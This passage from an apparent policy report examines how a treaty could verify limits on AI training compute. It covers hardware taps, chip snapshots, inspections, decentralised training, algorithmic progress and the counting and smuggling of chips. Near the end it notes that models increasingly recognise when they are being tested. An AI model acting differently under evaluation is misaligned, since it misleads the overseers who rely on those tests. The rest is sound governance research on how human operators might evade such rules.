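The device computes a hash of the data that crosses the boundary. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and nobody can turn back into the original. The verifier receives only the hashes and their times. Later it picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

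Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. An operator could also try to smuggle information out in unused parts of data packets or in tiny delays between them. The device prevents this by overwriting those parts with random values that both sides helped to generate and by evening out the timing.

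Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a trained model out of the data centre, but it would not stop forbidden training inside. Keeping the model in also requires physical security, since someone could carry it out on a disk. An operator could also leave the model inside and use it there, for example to find better training methods that fit in a short message. Taps between the chips could detect the training itself, but they would have to handle much more traffic.

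### Memory snapshots

Shavit proposes that each chip record its own activity. Its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would occasionally save a copy, or snapshot, of the model weights in its memory. For every training run, the owner would keep a transcript containing the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages. When inspectors selected a chip, the owner would have to match its snapshots to a transcript. The inspectors and the owner would then repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript led to those weights.

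Inspectors would see hashes instead of the weights and data themselves. They could still learn how much computing a training run used or whether its data included code for cyberattacks, so the method could enforce more detailed rules than a compute threshold.

The owner must not be able to switch off or alter the snapshots. Shavit therefore relies on security features in the hardware, and he acknowledged in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked them. A simpler log would count only the operations a chip performs. H100s already have counters that do this, but they were designed to help find software faults, not to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

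### Re-running declared work

Network taps and memory snapshots both depend on someone repeating part of a declared job. The operator would not want to send its model to the verifier's computer, and the verifier would have little reason to believe a result from the operator's computer. They therefore need a computer that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It could be small, since it would repeat only a sample of the work. It would report only whether the result matched, but it would handle the operator's code, data and weights, so a security failure could expose all of them.

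Repeating a job does not always give exactly the same result, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and language models often generate text partly at random. The verifier has to allow for small differences, and a cheat could exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might design code or data specifically to pass a partial re-run.

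A successful re-run is evidence that the chips did the declared job, but they may have done other work too. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the computing used by all the declared jobs with a total estimated from power readings. Re-running also shows how much energy the declared work should have taken, which makes the power readings more useful. With re-running and other restrictions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the hidden work that a power meter could miss from 1.16 times an A100's capacity to 0.059 times.

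If the same fraction applied to H100s, an operator with 50,000 of them could hide up to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the threshold of 10^25. This estimate is a pessimistic limit, so a real cheat would probably hide less. Even so, a verifier could not rely on power readings and re-running alone to enforce the threshold at a site that large.

### Full inspection

Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of AI developers that include interviews, audits of training records and possibly reviews of code. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests stationing auditors permanently inside leading companies. The US nuclear regulator has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978. Scher also suggests having an AI system read the code and report only possible violations. This would reveal less to the inspectors, but they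 would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Whistleblowers could report jobs that the company left out of its records. Scher bases this idea on the whistleblower programme of the SEC, the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Governments could start inspections like these without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for technical methods that are not ready, so a treaty signed soon would probably need more intrusive checks than one signed after years of development.

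### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Developers often use reinforcement learning after the main training run. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a programming problem, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well the attempts did. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chip time.

The classifiers detect changes to the parameters. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update, and Kimpson counted a five-second window as training only if it contained a complete training step. Neither study included reinforcement learning. A chip that only generated solutions during reinforcement learning would look like one serving customers, because it would be doing the same kind of work.

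Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 8,000 generating attempts and 2,000 updating the model. A perfect detector of parameter updates would identify only those 2,000 chips. If every chip did the same amount of computation, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to use only 10^25.

Limits on bandwidth are also less effective here. The groups that write solutions mostly need to send text, which the slow links allow. They also need regular copies of the updated model, and sending all 100 billion parameters in the earlier example would take nearly three hours. But if the developer changed only 1 per cent of the parameters, sending the changes would take less than two minutes.

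A treaty would also have to define which text generation counts as training. If it counted only the computation used to update the model, developers could do much more reinforcement learning without reaching the threshold. If it also counted the generation of all text used for training, it would sometimes include ordinary customer service, because a company could save its customers' conversations and ratings and train on them months later. No measurement made during the conversations could show this in advance.

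Snapshots could help detect ongoing reinforcement learning. A model that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks, while chips in a reinforcement learning run receive new ones every few minutes or hours. Hashes of the weights would show how often the weights changed without revealing them. Lawful services also update their models, so the owner would still have to explain the changes. Shavit's transcripts could provide that explanation, since they would let a verifier check what fraction of a run's steps used reinforcement learning.

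## The view that training compute is a fading measure

Suppose a verifier could account for every hour of every AI chip and show that no training run had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues point out that it would still take a separate analysis to establish whether the limit addresses the risk. Sceptics of compute thresholds expect any fixed limit to address the risk less well every year, because training a model to a given ability takes fewer and fewer operations.

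Many of the people who make this case still want limits on AI. Scher, who works on how to verify a halt, cites a 2024 critique of thresholds by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, along with similar work, for the point that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. His MIRI colleague Peter Barnett gives two conditions for a threshold to work in *The Closing Window*: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model trainable below the threshold must be harmless. Better algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and improvements made after training could each break one or both conditions.

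### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress, such as better model designs or training methods, reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. Barnett reports estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a developer could match a year-old model with a third of the compute.

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to measure how much compute a model needed in its main training run to predict text with a given accuracy. The requirement halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly reductions of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

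The high figure is from a December 2025 post by Scher, *Catch-Up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and measured the least compute needed to match a benchmark score that an earlier model had reached. Benchmarks test tasks such as mathematics and programming, and developers can raise the scores substantially with further training after the main run. Ho and colleagues left out this further training. A developer who is catching up can also train on a stronger model's answers, so part of the reduction in compute depends on someone else having done a larger run.

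The right rate therefore depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to stop more people from building models as good as today's best, the catch-up rate applies. If it is meant to prevent abilities that no model has yet, developers have no stronger model to copy from, so the true rate is probably nearer the low end.

A single yearly factor is also a simplification. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A method that saves 90 per cent of the compute in a huge run might save much less on a small cluster, so someone with a few hundred chips may not benefit from every gain at the frontier. Anson Ho titled his 2026 article on the subject *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

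### From 29,000 chips to one

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s 100 days. If algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability after *t* years is:

chips needed = 29,000 ÷ *g*^*t*

If the number falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches about 9,700 after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,070 after three, and drops below 1,000 about a month later. At a factor of 6 a year, it drops below 1,000 in just under two years, and at a factor of 60, in about ten months. The table extends the calculation to smaller clusters.

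| Chips sufficient for the same capability in 100 days | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 290 H100s (10^24 FLOP) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s | 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| One H100 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

MIRI's draft agreement bans training above the limit in the second row and lets people keep unmonitored clusters up to the size in the third. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and the bottom row is close to that point.

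Nobody knows whether any of these rates would last that long, and the bottom row in particular extrapolates far beyond the evidence. But the higher rows matter for a ten-year treaty, because even the slowest of the three rates would bring a 29,000-chip capability within reach of an unmonitored cluster before the treaty ends.

### Training over the internet

Algorithmic progress reduces the total computation a developer needs. Better methods for distributed training let a developer spread the same computation over more sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train a model over the internet without central control.

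Large companies have already trained several frontier models on chips in more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it predicts that developers will enlarge single sites first. Runs split across such sites are a manageable problem for a chip registry, because the sites are huge and their owners are known.

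Training over the internet threatens a registry more, because each site can be small. Kryś and colleagues warn that it would make forbidden runs harder to detect and shut down. They also expect "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, as money launderers split up deposits. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents one such system, says that decentralised training attacks the bottleneck on which compute governance relies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

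The main obstacle to decentralized training over the internet is bandwidth. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If computers on such connections exchanged full updates after every training step, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years.

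*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how sites jointly training a model with 72 billion parameters reduced the data they had to send. In ordinary training, each site would have to send a 32-bit number for every parameter, or 288 gigabytes, which would take nearly 11 hours at 60 megabits a second. These sites instead trained alone for 30 steps between uploads. Each site then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, with each change rounded to 2 bits and another 12 bits to identify its parameter. That comes to about 2 gigabytes, which takes under five minutes to upload. Each site saved the changes it left out and added them to the next round, so most of the information eventually got through.

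The table compares this run with two other decentralised runs and a large centralised one. Where the developers do not report the training compute, the table uses the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Sites | Communication | Efficiency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in all | About 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 of training | Similar to an ordinary model trained with similar compute |
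| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 5 × 10^23 | About 20, with at least 8 B200s each | Updates compressed 146-fold, after every 30 steps | Similar to Llama 2 70B, a centralised model from 2023 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | About 3 × 10^22 | 330, mostly consumer GPUs | Ordinary internet connections | 63% of a centralised run's efficiency |
| Grok 4 (centralised) | Not public | About 5 × 10^26 | Large data centres | Fast dedicated links | Among the best models of 2025 |

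The number of sites for Covenant-72B comes from the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, which compares the model to standard models of 2023 or 2024. The Pluralis figures are from *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1-gigabit connections in 2025, but does not state the training compute.

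Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, but it is good evidence that the method works. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on the same test, where guessing gives 25. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data.

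### How much larger these runs could get

The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest centralised runs has recently grown about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts they will. Bandwidth is less of a barrier than the number of chips that volunteers and small companies can assemble. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at a speed that would deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still count as a frontier run.

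Adding sites also makes training less efficient. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the same loss recurred with every eightfold increase, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one. Matching a centralised run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would then take about 174,000 H100s instead of 29,000. At 16 chips per site, that is nearly 11,000 sites. These figures are a crude extrapolation from small experiments, and newer methods may do better. *SPICE* (2026) reports that having each site send less data to more of the others limits the loss of quality as the number of sites grows.

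Volunteer networks are also a poor guide to what a government could do. A government could buy identical chips, lease fast private links and use 50 sites instead of 11,000. It would lose much less efficiency, but each site would be larger and easier to find. It would also have to keep the project secret, whereas Covenant AI and Pluralis recruited strangers in public.

### Improvement after training

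A training threshold also does not account for what people do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* compares the existing legal thresholds, including the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and finds that none imposes duties tied to inference. Yet extra inference can improve a model's performance without further training.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task, needs far less compute than the original training. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, which is a thousandth of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model. A treaty could count the original training towards the total, so that any fine-tuning of a large model fell under its rules. But the chip registry would show only 16 chips, and the verifier would have to know which model they were training.

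Running a model takes even less hardware. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, so 16 H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, can hold them. If someone released a dangerous model of that size, people could run it on clusters that MIRI's draft agreement does not monitor. Deleting the model would not help much, because there is no reliable way to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

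Heavy use of inference is easier to control. If a model became dangerous only after millions of attempts at a problem, the user would need a large cluster, which inspectors would probably already be monitoring under a treaty. But the inspectors would have to find out what the model was working on, which requires much more access than checking that no training is taking place.

### Whether the largest runs are still the ones to watch

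Defenders of thresholds reply that better algorithms help everyone, including the companies with the most chips. The largest training runs should therefore still produce the most capable models, even if smaller runs later match them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a threshold as an initial filter that selects models for other tests, which determine whether they are dangerous.

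This is a good reply if the danger comes from being ahead. For example, the first model that can find a new kind of software flaw is most dangerous before defenders have an equally capable model, so it makes sense to watch the largest runs. The reply is weaker if an ability is dangerous regardless of who else has it. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would still be dangerous after a rival trained a better one. Treaties that ban training above a limit mostly aim at dangers of the second kind, and they would need to keep the ability out of reach permanently.

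A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. Regulators who use the threshold as a filter may want to raise it to avoid spending time on models that are no longer remarkable, but governments trying to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to lower it.

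### Lowering the threshold

To keep blocking the same capability, governments would have to divide the threshold by the rate of algorithmic progress every year. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. If they became 60 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to drop to about 5 × 10^20 over the same period, which a single H100 can perform in two weeks.

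Each reduction in the limit brings more people under the rules. Inspectors deal mainly with large companies and governments at the original limit, but at a few hundred chips they also have to deal with universities, start-ups and hospitals. In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, the search for hidden sites would fail first as the limit fell, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Monitoring known data centres would cost more but would still work, since inspectors check chips individually. Tracking new chips from the factory would also still work, although it would become easier to steal enough of them in transit to exceed the limit.

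The analysis supports part of the case for counting chips at the factory, since that method depends least on the size of the threshold. It also means a registry with small gaps becomes less useful over time. A thousand missing chips are too few for a training run that needs 29,000 today, but they would be enough for it after about three years of progress at the slowest rate.

### Memory limits on unmonitored clusters

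Another reply is to make small clusters less useful for training. MIRI's draft agreement originally required only clusters faster than 16 H100s to be registered. A cheater could have stayed below that limit by using slower chips with a lot of memory. About 110 of Nvidia's H20s are as fast as 16 H100s, but they have more than 10 terabytes of memory, while the H100s have 1.28.

In the simplest kind of distributed training, memory limits the size of the model because every site holds a complete copy. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. That would reduce the largest cluster of H20s that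 could go unregistered from about 110 chips to 13. It would also cover each site in the Covenant-72B run, although the original rule already covered those sites because of their computing speed.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments and accounts for methods that split a model between sites. A doubled cost might not deter a wealthy government. The larger number of sites is probably the greater obstacle, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places and any technician could report the project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists whistleblowing alongside chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on memory and computing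 speed.

The rule would reveal few secrets, since inspectors would not see any code. But owners would have to register quite ordinary equipment. One new server with eight B200s exceeds the limit, so a company that bought a single machine to run its own chatbot would have to accept monitoring. If the memory limit is not enough, Barnett suggests that governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters again, or have internet providers look for traffic that resembles distributed training. The providers' search would include the traffic of people who own no AI chips, and a skilled cheat might still disguise the transfers.

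### Restricting research

All these measures would last longer if algorithms stopped improving. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions but doesn't specify which research a treaty should ban.

Early experiments are the hardest part to police. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If they use monitored data centres for this, inspectors could check the training code for methods that nobody had used before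 the ban.

Researchers are scarcer than small clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them are relevant to frontier development, and guesses that making their work illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a gain of 3 times a year would become about 1.1 times, and a gain of 60 times a year would become about 1.5 times. The fall from 29,000 chips to 1,000 would then take about 31 years instead of 3 at the lower rate, or 8 years instead of 10 months at the higher one. The guess is speculative, but even a partly effective ban could keep a threshold useful for years longer.

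The price is much closer surveillance of researchers. The table gives some of the methods in Scher's list that go furthest beyond counting chips.

| Method | What inspectors would see or control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on work computers | Researchers' files and activity | Researchers can use other devices |
| Secured workplaces | Where researchers work and which devices they bring | Covers only declared organisations |
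| Review before publication | Unpublished results | Secret projects do not submit papers |
| Screening of inference | Users' prompts and models' answers | Users can disguise the work, or use unmonitored chips |
| Search warrants | Homes, offices, files and computers | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Interviews, possibly with lie detectors | What researchers know | Lie detectors are unreliable |

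Automated screening would limit what inspectors see, but Scher warns that governments could still misuse the powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A treaty that began with chip counts to avoid intrusive audits could eventually allow inspectors to read researchers' files and chatbot users' conversations.

Research bans would also work less well if AI systems took over the research. An agency can keep track of a few thousand experts, but people can copy a capable model onto any suitable hardware. Scher points out that a secret project would then need only chips, whereas today it also needs people with rare skills. Undeclared clusters would therefore matter even more, including those too small to train a frontier model.

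### Signs that a threshold has stopped working

The clearest evidence would be a model trained lawfully below the threshold that had the ability the threshold was meant to prevent. A treaty body could look for one by regularly testing models trained below the threshold. The testers would have to give each model plenty of inference compute and try fine-tuning it, since a determined user would do both. Finding a model with that ability would show that the threshold was too high. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the threshold was low enough because, as Scher notes, testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

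Governments could get earlier warning that a compute threshold is failing by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach a fixed score on a test. For example, if a worrying score took 10^27 FLOP two years ago and 10^26 last year, a threshold of 10^25 would be close to failing now. The record would miss secret models, and it would be less informative if a treaty had stopped most developers from trying to reach that score.

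For decentralised training, the sign to watch for is a large run whose sites are all below the registration limit. No published run has yet met both conditions. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow, but each of its sites was above the registration limit. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer GPUs but used about a fortieth of that amount.

Barnett warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and recommends acting early. They could do this by setting the threshold below the estimated danger level by as much as algorithms are likely to improve before the next revision. If that revision were two years away, the margin would have to be 9-fold if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and 3,600-fold if they became 60 times as efficient. For an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 10^25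 FLOP with the smaller margin and about 3 × 10^22 with the larger one. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower threshold in about 50 days.

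## Whether the count of chips can be complete

The number of chips a registry can safely miss falls as algorithms improve. Governments could start their count from Epoch AI's published estimates of how many AI chips each designer has sold and who owns them. These estimates rely on public information, so they give a rough idea of how complete a count could be before any treaty gives inspectors access to company records.

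### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many of each chip it sells, so Epoch AI works backwards from the company's revenue:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × share from one chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, the revenue shares come mostly from executives' comments on the results, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

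An estimate of the number of chips sold, when based on revenue, depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and the similar H200s. At an average price of $30,000, that is about 4.2 million chips, but at $25,000 it is about 5.04 million. The additional 840,000 chips could perform 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

One check on the method comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. That is close for an outside estimate, but a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the shortfall in Blackwells equals the computing power of more than a million H100s.

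Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia. Across all the chip designers it covers, most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals have an upper end about twice the lower end.

### The balance for the whole world

Koopmanschap and Barten used these figures to work out how many of the world's AI chips outsiders can trace. They describe the world total as 20.2 million chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Inspectors would therefore have to find a different number of physical chips.

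| | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Sold to Chinese buyers, as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 16.6% |

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the last two rows, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. At 40 per cent utilisation, a million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, seven times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4, which is one of the largest published estimates for a training run. A million H100s is also nearly as much capacity as Anthropic was using for all its work at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

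One owner is unlikely to have all of the million untraced chips. A single site that size would rival Stargate Abilene in Texas, which has the second-largest computing capacity of the data centres Epoch AI lists. But an owner with only 3 per cent of the untraced chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The table is also not a true material balance. At a nuclear plant, inspectors measure the plutonium and compare the result with the plant's records. Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing its sales estimates among the buyers, so the two sets of figures agree by design, and comparing them cannot reveal a missing chip. "Untraced" means that researchers do not know who bought the chips, although the seller probably does.

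Simple bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the gap. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its ownership data. This inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026.

Data centres provide more independent evidence, because researchers can confirm that the buildings exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities with 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre map estimates that the map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by early December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the capacity missing from the earlier map was therefore probably left out because researchers had not got to it yet,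 not because it was hidden. The evidence is still only partly independent, since Epoch AI often infers which chips a building contains from its estimates of what the owner bought.

Another check uses customs records, which suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The ownership data and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling together give about 9 per cent for the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods and need not match exactly, but they are reassuringly close. Even so, a difference of one percentage point of the world total would matter for a treaty, because it is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

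### Chips sold before the registry starts

A registry that records chips as they leave the factory misses every chip sold before it opened, and the number of those chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the chip designers in its data combined had sold by the end of 2025. On that forecast, a registry that opened in 2027 would have to add more than 40 million H100-equivalents that had already been sold.

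Most AI chips should be easy to register because a few large companies own them. Chips in Epoch AI's "Other" category would be harder. According to its *FAQ* on chip ownership, this category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. Some of these owners will have resold chips or gone out of business.

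The public count leaves out the oldest chips, because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips. Sales have grown so fast that neither choice changes the world total much, but someone could still use old chips to break a treaty. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in 2020, and each one has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H100. A violator with 92,000 uncounted A100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

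Timing would also produce gaps where nobody had cheated. Epoch AI generally counts an Nvidia chip once Nvidia has delivered it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chip may not be in use in a data centre until months later. At the 2026 rate, Nvidia ships about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month. If inspectors compared factory records from the end of December with data-centre declarations from the end of November, they could find nearly 2 million apparently missing. Everyone holding chips, including assemblers, shippers and warehouses, would have to report their holdings for the same day.

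### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from official records while a government is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares three estimates of this smuggling, including one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

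| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted part of the CNAS method.

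Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, working from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

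On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. A similar calculation for 2025 brought the total to 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the export calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Before the other adjustments, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of between about 350,000 and 2.8 million.

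A few large cases account for most of the allegations:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Source of the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Two cases in Singapore | About 15,600 | About 15,600 | Criminal charges, 2025 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | US plea deal, 2025 |
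| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | US criminal charges, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US criminal charges, 2025 |

Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the total ended up there. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so officials may know about other cases that are not public.

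Something like a material balance exposed the Megaspeed case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The case shows that a seller can check a customer's stock and find a large gap, though the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found more evidence of diverted chips in six months of government records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

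Another clue came from comparing two countries' trade figures, much as the chemical weapons inspectors do. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers costing $40,000 per chip, it would represent 80,000 chips. But some of the difference could come from other servers, or from goods that the two countries classify differently.

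The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents should not be added to the million chips with no known owner, because many may already be among them. Smugglers mostly divert chips that Nvidia has already sold, so Epoch AI's sales figures include them.

A treaty that included China could bring some of the chips smuggled there into the count. Selling these chips is not illegal within China, so their owners may have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government. But owners would have a reason to keep chips off a registry if registering a chip meant losing it or exposing its supplier. An amnesty would make the count more complete, though it would also reward people who broke American law.

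### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Although this is a small part of the industry's supply, a treaty would still have to account for it, because together the chips could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

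Outsiders also know less about Huawei's production than about Nvidia's. Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures for past sales, and for 2026 it estimates how many chips Huawei can equip with memory. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output could reach 6 per cent of Nvidia's, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty is around half a million H100-equivalents.

High-bandwidth memory is a less useful cross-check here than it is for Nvidia. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2026 production divides as follows:

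| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably a slower type, not HBM |
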